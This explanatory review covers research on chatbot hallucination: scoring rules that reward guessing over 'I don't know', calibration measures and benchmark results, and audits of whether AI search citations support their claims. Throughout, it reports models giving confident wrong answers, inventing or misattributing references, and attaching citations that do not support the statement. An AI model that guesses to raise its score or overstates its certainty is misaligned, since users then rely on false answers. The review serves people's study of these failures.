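Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests from four leaderboards, including tests of graduate-level science, mathematics and programming. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations, so an invented answer may score higher than an honest admission of not knowing.

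OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini were both tested on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini declined far more often, and got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put o4-mini first. When researchers told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's extra guesses added about 6 percentage points of right answers and 56 of wrong ones, so fewer than one in ten of them were correct.

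### Telling the model the penalty

If a test penalizes wrong answers without stating the penalty, a model cannot infer how cautious its answers should be. The right level of caution varies because some mistakes do more harm than others, as inventing a lift's weight limit does compared with inventing the meaning of an acronym. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open-rubric" tests, which state the scoring rule in the question. They want developers to add such rules to the main tests already used to rank models, because few people pay attention to separate hallucination tests.

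A February 2026 experiment tested whether this would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered the SimpleQA questions. The method was a consistency check in which each model answered twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system returned the first, and if not, it abstained. Abstaining makes no sense under an open rubric with no penalty for wrong answers, so in that case the model picked the better of its two answers.

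Each cell below gives the average score without the check, then with it.

| Model | No rule stated, L = 0 | No rule stated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
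| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's ordinary accuracy, given in the first column, but it also removes many errors. GPT-5's wrong answers (the difference between the first two columns) fell from about 44% to 14%, while its right answers fell only from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. When the rule was stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty the team tried, including zero.

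However, the second column shows that a penalty favours the check even when nobody tells the model about it. Stating the rule mainly removes the conflict at zero penalty, partly because the system then uses a different procedure. The gain there is only one or two points, even though the system has to write two answers and compare them.

Stating the rule also raised GPT-5's score without the check from 0.05 to 0.18 at L = 1, and the models generally abstained more as the penalty increased. But they did not abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher.

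### Errors that are not guesses

Some false answers have little to do with rare facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3". A model may receive the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K instead of eight letters, which makes counting letters harder. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out and got it right. Invented references may also have more to do with how a network stores information than with missing information. Authors list their publications in many places, so few titles should appear only once in the training data, yet chatbots are notorious for making them up.

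In other cases, such as popular misconceptions, a model states a falsehood confidently because its training data strongly supports it. The chatbots that still named Francis as Pope in May 2025 were repeating something that had been true, and widely reported, for twelve years. A penalty for wrong answers would not have prevented this error if their training data made Francis the near-certain answer. They needed newer information, or a way to recognize that theirs might be out of date.

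Search can supply newer information, but Kalai and colleagues point out that a model under ordinary scoring still gains by guessing when its search finds nothing useful. A better incentive to abstain might have prevented some of the errors that followed a fruitless search in Suzgun and colleagues' news test. It would help less where the search had found a page with different details, because a chatbot that accepts such a page without question will treat its answer as well supported.

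Models can also state falsehoods because the question itself contains a false premise. Most questions in ordinary text rest on true assumptions, so a model that imitates this text will usually accept the premise and continue from it. Kalai and colleagues describe a general version of this problem, in which models do worse on questions unlike those in their training data. But models sometimes fail even when they notice the mistake. In the news test, Claude often noted the planted error while reasoning and still chose the wrong option.

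*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) looks for the cause inside the network of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers found internal features (patterns of activity) that make the model decline by default to answer questions about a person, and "known answer" features that suppress this default when the name is familiar. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered basketball, but it declined to answer the same question about the made-up name Michael Batkin. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, it replied that Batkin plays chess.

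This mechanism can misfire on its own when a name is familiar but the model lacks the particular fact. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known computer scientist, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. This would explain why a chatbot might say it has no information about a stranger but invent details about a minor public figure. However, the researchers studied only a few prompts in one fairly small model, and their method captures only part of what the network computes.

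*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers a way to measure how confident a model must be before it answers. Google's open model Gemma 3 27B tended to abstain when its confidence fell below about 39%, and it abstained more when the instructions set a higher threshold. One would expect a 39% threshold if a wrong answer lost about 0.6 points, so the model was only modestly more cautious than accuracy scoring rewards.

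### How far scoring explains the guessing

The incentive to guess follows from the arithmetic, but it is harder to show that this incentive makes chatbots guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's plain-language summary, accepts that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Kalai and colleagues argue that the influence is indirect, because developers use test scores to choose their data, model designs and training methods. Their experiment shows which method a given scoring rule would favour, but it does not compare models trained under different rules. GPT-5-mini is also a partial counterexample, since OpenAI released it even though it abstains often, which lowers its accuracy score.

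In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested whether models follow an instruction to abstain when their confidence is below a stated threshold. The main experiment used 12 versions of four small open models. With the threshold at 75%, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the wording affected abstention far more than the threshold did. Without the line, some models declined a question at a low threshold but answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent with the instruction if their confidence stayed the same.

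Larger open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, also barely responded to the threshold once the prompt offered "I abstain" as an option. The leading commercial models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment did better, so the ability may come with scale or with different training. Moon's result does not refute the open-rubric proposal, which aims to change what developers optimise rather than to fix finished models by adding a sentence to the prompt. But a high abstention rate on such a test does not prove that a model has weighed the stakes.

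Training a model to follow the threshold has proved difficult too. Moon trained one of the small models at two thresholds, 50% and 90%. It answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at an easier 30% threshold it had not seen in training. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" made it answer more than 90% of questions at the 75% threshold, up from 1%. A version trained at four thresholds behaved more sensibly, but adding the same sentence still disrupted its behaviour. Moon cites earlier work by Mohamadi and colleagues, in which a single model trained on many penalties responded only weakly to them, while separate models, each trained on one penalty, did well when the penalty was high. That suggests scoring in training can change how much a model guesses, even if a single model adapts poorly to different penalties.

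Researchers also disagree about whether developers could ever eliminate hallucinations. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that basic limits make some hallucination unavoidable and that scoring makes it worse. Kalai and colleagues had already disputed earlier claims that hallucinations are inevitable, pointing out that a system that used only a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate. Both can be right, because such a system would be of little use to most people. Kalai and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text. Reducing errors may therefore make answers more alike.

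Some developers have begun to report scores that penalise errors. Kalai and colleagues point to Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, which uses a "net score" that adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. GPT-5-mini's SimpleQA results would give a net score of −4.8 points per 100 questions and o4-mini's would give −56.2, although o4-mini is the more accurate of the two. Under this scoring, guessing is worthwhile above 50% confidence, a threshold that is too low for a question about a drug dose and perhaps too high for a pub quiz. It is also unclear from the published score whether Anthropic uses it to train or select models. Accuracy remains a common headline figure for SimpleQA, and Kalai and colleagues cite Google's November 2025 announcement of Gemini 3 as an example.

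## Do models know when they are likely to be wrong, and do they say so?

Deducting marks for wrong answers helps only if a model's confident answers are usually right. Users need this too, because a chatbot's 90% confidence rating is useful to them only if about nine in ten answers with that rating are right and its guesses get lower ratings.

### How to score confidence

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. To measure it, researchers collect many answers with a confidence attached and sort them into bins, for example 80–90% and 90–100%. They then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers n_b in each bin:

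ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability p_i and the outcome y_i, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/n) · Σ_i (p_i − y_i)²

Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, states 90% confidence every time and gets 70 right. All the answers fall into one bin, so the ECE is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. Each right answer adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the Brier sum and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the Brier score is (70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.25. If the model had stated 70% confidence every time, the ECE would be zero and the Brier score would be (70 × 0.09 + 30 × 0.49) / 100 = 0.21.

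A model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and gives 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check. Suppose it instead gives 90% confidence on half the questions and gets 45 of those 50 right, and gives 50% confidence on the other half and gets 25 right. It still has 70 right answers and an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but a user who checks only the second half will catch 25 of the 30 mistakes.

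Researchers measure this kind of separation with the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means the confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

| What the model states | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
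| 70% every time | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 90% on one half, 50% on the other | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 |

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) draws on work in weather forecasting to explain that the Brier score combines calibration, separation and a third quantity, a(1 − a), where a is the model's accuracy. This quantity is 0.21 in all three rows. Miscalibration adds 0.04 to it in the first row, and separation subtracts 0.04 in the last. A very accurate model can therefore get a good Brier score even if its stated confidence never changes.

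### Token probabilities, stated numbers and ordinary words

Researchers can measure a model's confidence from its token probabilities. If the model picks option B on a multiple-choice question, the measure is the probability it gave to "B". For a free-form answer, researchers often show the model what it wrote, ask whether it is true and read the probability of the token "True", a measure known as P(True). Many companies do not release these probabilities, even to researchers.

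A stated number is the figure a model gives when asked how sure it is. The model generates this number as text, like the rest of its answer, so it need not match the token probabilities. Most users see neither of these, only ordinary wording such as "probably" or "I'm not certain". In a 2025 version of its guidelines, quoted in *SpecEval* (2025), OpenAI told its models to express doubt in conversational language and to avoid percentages unless asked for them.

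Early results were encouraging. According to *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026), in 2022 Kadavath and colleagues found that models could sometimes judge their own answers by estimating the probability that they were true, known as P(True), and Lin and colleagues taught a model to express calibrated uncertainty in words. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after the first stage of training, but much less closely after later training. The same year, Tian and colleagues found that asking a preference-trained model to state its confidence as a number could work better than reading its token probabilities.

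*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that models' stated confidence was still too high when researchers simply asked for it. Small chat models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, still report confidence close to the maximum more than 90% of the time.

### How good the numbers are when someone asks

Larger models can do much better. In July 2026, *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions. One of the researchers wrote the questions, which the team keeps private so that they stay out of training data. A quarter are calculations, a quarter are physical puzzles and a quarter ask for an exact word from a book. The rest have answers that are practically unknowable, such as the colour of a kiosk on a particular Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026.

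Each model gave an answer and a probability that it was correct, with 25 described in the prompt as a random guess among four options. Guessing at random and stating 25% every time would give an average Brier score of 0.1875. The last column below is a(1 − a), the score each model would have got by stating its average accuracy, a, every time.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score for always stating average accuracy |
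|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (standard) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is not the best calibrated, because Claude Opus 4.6 has a slightly lower Brier score before rounding. That difference is much smaller than the variation between runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro make the point better. They were right equally often, but Sonnet's stated confidence was far more useful.

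Five of the 15 models scored worse than the 0.1875 baseline. This baseline is harder to beat than it looks, because a model that guesses but accurately states its chance of being right gets a good score. A model that was right 70% of the time and always stated 70% confidence would score 0.21, which is also worse than the baseline. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is the clearest failure, since it would have scored much better by stating 55% confidence every time. Its stated confidence was nearly always either about 25% or at least 80%.

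The human result comes from one volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, so it is weak evidence about people in general. On the unknowable questions, the better models usually gave a confidence of 25% but were right more often than that, perhaps because the wrong options contained clues to the answer.

A September audit gives a less favourable picture. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had six companies' leading models answer 41 questions, three times each, by searching a folder of invented financial documents. One version of the folder held only the relevant documents, and the other added many irrelevant ones. With only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol always gave at least 90% confidence, averaging about 98%, and was right 83% of the time. With the full folder, the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence again averaged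 98%, and 81% of them were right.

The confidence stated by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was much closer to its accuracy. When it stated a confidence of 90% or more, the average was about 94% in both versions, and it was right 95% of the time with the relevant documents and 89% with the full folder. Across all six models, 72% of the wrong answers from the full folder had a stated confidence of at least 80%.

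The automatic grader makes these figures look somewhat worse than they should because it marked some correct answers wrong for their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Allowing for such variants changed 46 of about 1,470 answers from wrong to right, or about three percentage points on average, which probably wouldn't close the gap for GPT-5.6-sol. A broader but provisional regrading cut the 72% to about 50%.

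### Why the two studies give different impressions

The results differ partly because the measures differ. The Brier score improves when a model is right more often, while Sánchez looks at the gap between confidence and accuracy. If GPT-5.6-sol had stated 98.5% confidence for every answer and got 83% right, its Brier score would be about 0.17. That would beat the random baseline and put it in the middle of the ConfidenceBench table, even though its stated confidence would not help identify its mistakes.

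The questions also differ. ConfidenceBench includes questions that a model can easily recognise as ones it cannot answer, and its prompt gives the correct confidence figure for a guess. In Sánchez's audit, every question had an answer somewhere in the folder. A model that finds a plausible document may have no sign that it has missed a better one. Chatbots in the news tests similarly answered from pages that gave the wrong details.

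The difficulty of a question also has a large effect on how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. But they were too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones, a pattern psychologists had already found in people.

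One study varied difficulty without changing the subject by asking models to guess the age at which someone would die, given their sex and an age they had already reached. The models also gave the probability that their guess was within a certain number of years of the truth, which the study checked against official life tables. For a guess within one year, the models stated 34% on average, while the true probability was 10%. Within 20 years, they stated 81%, while the true probability was 92%. Stated confidence rose as the task got easier, but by less than the true probability did, so whether a study finds overconfidence depends heavily on how hard its questions are. For models that reason before answering, stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the others.

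Meyer and colleagues found that the models' stated confidence separated right from wrong answers very well on 99 trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.96 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.94 for Claude Sonnet 5. These figures are rough because each model made fewer than ten mistakes. When the researchers reworded the request for confidence without changing the answer, the stated confidence crossed an 80% threshold for between 4% and 9% of answers. They also checked every apparent error by hand and found that several were correct answers. A correct answer marked wrong looks like overconfidence, and removing these cases improved both models' apparent calibration.

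### Whether models have a better estimate than they state

A model could have useful information about its chance of being right and still state an inaccurate confidence level. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, compared stated confidence with token probabilities. Models answered a question and rated their confidence. Later they were given their answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know".

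In four models that did not reason first, token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62–0.80, compared with 0.51–0.68 for the confidence ratings the models stated on a scale of 0 to 100. The stated ratings were better at predicting whether the model would stand by its answer. When Kumaran removed the part of the ratings that overlapped with token probabilities, the remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer but barely predicted whether the answer was correct. A high stated rating may therefore be more a sign that the model will keep its answer than that the answer is probably true.

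*Knowing Without Naming* (2026) reports a similar gap, with an AUROC of 0.72–0.84 for P(True) and 0.50–0.59 for the confidence numbers that models state. But token probabilities can also be unreliable. Michael and colleagues point out that once a model has written "therefore the answer is C", the token "C" becomes very likely even if the reasoning was wrong.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, examined the internal states of three families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A model's internal state at each step is a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The researchers had a model attempt each question 50 times to measure how often it was right. They then looked for a direction in this space that separated the states for questions the model usually got right from those for questions it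 usually got wrong. In one model, position along this direction had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy, although nobody had asked the model about its confidence.

They found another direction that tracked the confidence the model stated. The cosine similarity between the two directions was below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Two directions in such a large space can easily be nearly at right angles by chance, so they also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity, which were almost as far apart as random sets. The model therefore seems to make little use of the information that best predicts its accuracy when it states its confidence. The problem was worse when the model answered a question and rated its confidence in the same reply.

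Miao and Ungar then used the first direction to estimate the model's accuracy on each question from its internal state. While the model was writing its confidence, they added a multiple of the confidence direction to that state, chosen to bring the stated number into line with the estimate. On mathematics problems, this "steering" cut the ECE from 0.15 to 0.04 in Llama, from 0.35 to 0.03 in Mistral and from 0.36 to 0.11 in Qwen. The method is far from a practical product, since it needs questions with known answers to set up and averages 50 confidence ratings for each question.

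It is also unclear how much hidden self-knowledge models have. The signal in their internal states may mostly reflect how hard the question looks, which an outsider could also judge. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), internal states improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over simple features of the question. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that ten features of the visible answer did at least as well as internal states. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for the confidence visible in a model's output removed an average of 60% of the internal signal across 14 models.

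A good estimate of difficulty would still be more useful to users than a number that is always near 100. But correcting the stated number can't reveal a mistake if nothing inside the model distinguishes it from a right answer, as may happen when the model has learned a popular misconception. In Gemma 3 27B, the internal state that influenced both kinds of confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59, according to *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*.

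### Training models to give better numbers

Developers can also reward calibration directly. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, tested several such methods, including one with the reward

R = z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. The second term is the Brier penalty. A right answer at full confidence earns 1 point, a wrong answer at full confidence loses 1, and a wrong answer at zero confidence earns 0. The model can therefore score higher by stating low confidence when it is likely to be wrong, even if it has to answer.

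A weakness of this kind of training is that a model learns only from the confidence levels it tries. Before training, the three models that Wang and colleagues examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, so they had few chances to learn that a low number could earn a better reward.

The researchers therefore added an earlier stage in which the model learns from examples spread evenly across the confidence scale. The target confidence for each example is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the result of that answer, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If the model solves a problem 40% of the time, a right answer gets a target of 70% and a wrong one 20%, so the targets average 40% across all its answers to that problem. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, which the researchers trained on mathematics and also tested on general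 questions.

| Training | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, general | AUROC, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Reward for calibration too | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Balanced examples first, then the same reward | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

With the full method, accuracy rose from 59% to 67% in mathematics and stayed at about 45% on general questions. On general questions, most of the improvement was in calibration. The model learned to state lower confidence, which was closer to its accuracy, but it became only slightly better at telling which of its answers were wrong. Rewarding only correct answers made calibration on general questions worse.

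### How often chatbots volunteer doubt

All these studies had models state their confidence as a number, which few users ask for. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often five open models expressed doubt without being asked. Each model received 142 factual questions, once in full and once with a key detail missing. The models used a hedge such as "I think" or "might" in 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones, so the wording only weakly distinguished the two (AUROC 0.56).

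The 75% figure is probably somewhat too high as a measure of how often chatbots sound certain. The researchers grouped answers containing "likely" or "generally" with plain statements. They also told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged caveats.

When a model expresses confidence or doubt, its wording can indicate how likely it is to be right. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes a system in which a model states what it knows alongside what a document says. When a Qwen model used words such as "I am confident", it was right 80% of the time, compared with 42% for "I believe" or "likely" and 28% for "not sure" or "possibly". But 67% of its answers had no such wording, and 59% of those were right. A Llama model's accuracy followed the same order, but only 29% of its answers lacked such wording.

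Researchers can also check whether a model's wording reflects its own uncertainty, regardless of whether its answers are correct. They ask the same question repeatedly and see whether the answers contradict each other. Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 means that the wording is unrelated to this consistency, according to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026).

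The questions with missing details, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" with no chief named, gave models an obvious reason for doubt. The models asked for clarification or declined 34% of the time. When they answered, they were wrong 52% of the time, compared with 39% for the complete questions, but their wrong answers were not clearly more hedged. The models mentioned the missing detail or stated what they had assumed in only 27 of the 471 answers.

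## Do the cited sources support what the answer says?

A chatbot's wording rarely shows which of its statements are doubtful, so readers have to follow the links to be sure. Sourcing was the most common serious problem in the EBU and BBC audit of news answers, and other researchers have measured sourcing problems statement by statement.

Studies mainly use two measures. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Suppose an answer has ten statements and twelve citations. If the cited pages fully support six statements, recall is 6/10, or 60%. If nine citations support their statement, precision is 9/12, or 75%.

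Readers need both precision and recall to judge an answer. A chatbot that put one correct link in a ten-sentence answer would have 100% precision but 10% recall. One that attached every page it found to every sentence might have high recall, but its precision would be very low and the reader would have to search all of those pages.

Sometimes a page supports only part of a sentence. For example, a sentence might say that cycling strengthens the heart and lowers cholesterol, and cite one page for each benefit. If the two pages together support the whole sentence, both citations count as correct. If neither page mentions cholesterol, the sentence counts as unsupported, and the citation for the heart benefit also counts as incorrect.

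These definitions come from Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. In early 2023 they put 1,450 questions to each of four AI search engines, and 34 trained raters checked the answers against the cited pages. Average recall was 51.5% and average precision was 74.5%. The raters also scored how helpful each answer seemed on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Search engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Helpfulness |
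|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

YouChat greatly lowered the average recall, which was 65% for the other three. It also had the lowest precision, yet raters found it the most helpful. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between precision and helpfulness, but four search engines provide only weak evidence of a general rule. Their explanation is that Bing Chat often copied sentences from its sources, which made its citations accurate even when the sources did not fit the question. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied passages about biological evolution.

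A low score can reflect different problems. The link may be dead or invented, or the page may exist but not support the answer. The system may have written the answer first and then searched for a matching page, or the page may support the statement but be a poor source.

### Invented and dead links

CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports a February 2025 test of whether eight chatbots with search could identify news articles. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave each chatbot excerpts from 200 articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. They chose excerpts that brought up the original article in the first three results of an ordinary Google search.

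The chatbots answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity got 37% wrong and Grok 3 94%. Grok 3 gave 154 links that led to error pages, sometimes after identifying the right article. More than half of Gemini's responses contained invented or broken links. DeepSeek credited the wrong source 115 times out of 200. Other links worked but led to copies of the article on sites such as Yahoo News, where a reader could still check the text.

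The researchers tried each excerpt only once per chatbot, and the companies have since replaced these models. Few people paste in a passage and ask where it came from, but the task is relevant to ordinary answers because a system that adds citations to finished text has to do much the same thing.

More recent models with search seem to invent fewer references. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested AI agents on unsolved biomedical questions and found that almost all the papers they cited existed. The exception was GLM-5.1, which invented references, mostly clinical trial registration numbers.

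It is hard to say how many invented references have reached published papers. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17.0% of the references in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. After a reader's question, the researchers rechecked their data, found that errors in their own software had produced the figure, and withdrew it. Some fabricated references remained after the recheck, but automated checks can easily misclassify a badly extracted title as an invented paper.

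### Real pages that do not support the claim

A genuine title and a working link show that a cited paper exists, but not that it supports the claim. Of the 4,649 real citations in OpenBioRQ, 37% fully supported the claim, 47% supported part of it and 16% pointed to the wrong paper. A second AI grader put the share of wrong papers at 11%.

Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built an automated method, *DeepTRACE*, to find these mismatches and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They put 303 questions to nine public systems, some of them ordinary AI search engines and others "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write a long report. A language model split each answer into statements and marked the ones relevant to the question.

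The method then fills in two grids, with a row for each statement and a column for each source. In the citation matrix, C_ij is 1 if statement i cites source j and 0 if it does not. In the support matrix, F_ij is 1 if source j actually supports statement i. A language model fills in the support matrix by reading every source against every statement. Two of the measures are

citation accuracy = Σ C_ij F_ij / Σ C_ij

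citation thoroughness = Σ C_ij F_ij / Σ F_ij

Citation accuracy is similar to Liu and colleagues' precision. In Venkit and colleagues' example, four of an answer's seven citations are correct, so its accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. The support matrix contains ten ones, so thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%. Thoroughness is a harsh measure, because an answer that correctly cites one of five pages that support a fact scores only 20% for that fact.

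A statement counts as unsupported if every entry in its row of the support matrix is zero. This test is more lenient than citation recall because it counts support from any source the answer lists, including one attached to a different sentence. Many of the systems still did badly on it in August 2025.

| System | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy | One-sided answers to debate questions |
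|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5 web search | 58.9% | 31.4% | 69.7% |
| Gemini deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% | 80.1% |
| YouChat deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% | 63.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% | 63.1% |

Longer research did not generally produce better-supported answers than the ordinary search modes of You.com and Perplexity, which left 23–47% of statements unsupported. YouChat's deep research agent listed 57 sources per answer on average but cited only about a third of them.

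Some of these figures are hard to believe. Perplexity's deep research answers averaged 30 statements and about six citations, of which three or four were correct. If 97.5% of its relevant statements had no support, nearly all the correct citations must have been attached to statements that the language model had marked as irrelevant. The paper also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in one place and 40.3% in another. In a check of 100 cases, the automated judgements of support correlated only moderately with human judgements (0.62). GPT-5 was the default judge, and the best-scoring system also ran on GPT-5.

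Two audits of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, reached very different figures. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 overviews. A language model broke these into 98,020 claims and compared them with the cited pages. It found support for 89% of the claims. Another 7.0% appeared on none of the cited pages, 2.7% were contradicted by a cited page, and the cited pages disagreed about 1.4%. In 42% of the overviews, the cited pages supported every claim.

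The true failure rate may be lower than 11%, because the researchers did not read social media posts. Many of the unsupported claims appeared in overviews that cited at least one such post. If the posts supported all of those claims, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather forecasts had also changed by the time the researchers downloaded the pages.

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues collected overviews for 3,611 health questions in September 2026 (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026). They estimate that the cited pages supported 57% of the statements that had a citation, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. Of all statements, 21% were factual claims with no citation. If these count as failures, as they would under Liu and colleagues' definition, citation recall was about 40%. One overview included advice to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the cited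 pages gave that advice.

Xu and colleagues had found support for 95% of claims about health, but their sample contained only 74 health overviews, from trending searches. Agnoli and colleagues used questions that averaged 44 words and often described a patient's situation. They also checked only the pages cited for each particular statement, which is closer to what a reader does by clicking the link next to a sentence. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited in the overview, so their audit could pass a correct claim even if its own link was wrong.

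Differences between the two automated checkers may also explain part of the gap. Human reviewers agreed with Xu and colleagues' checker in 98 of 100 cases, but with Agnoli and colleagues' checker in only 81. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, the humans found support that the checker had missed. The 57% estimate already corrects for this; the uncorrected figure was 47%.

Automated checkers could also catch mismatches before a reader sees them. In *ScientistCrew* (2026), researchers changed citations in scientific papers to point to related but wrong papers. In three repeated tests, an AI citation checker caught every altered citation and flagged none of the unchanged ones. But citations that a model gets wrong by itself may be harder to catch than planted ones.

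### Pages found after the answer was written

A chatbot can write an answer from what its model learned in training and then search for pages that agree with it. The cited page may therefore not be where the statement came from, though readers naturally assume it is. Liu and colleagues mention a 2022 method of this kind by Gao and colleagues that edits finished text and adds sources to it.

A link added in this way can be accurate and let the reader check the statement, but it reveals little about how the system arrived at the answer. A search for pages that agree with a statement may also miss better pages that contradict it. Citation recall and precision cannot detect this, because they are based only on comparing the statement with the cited page.

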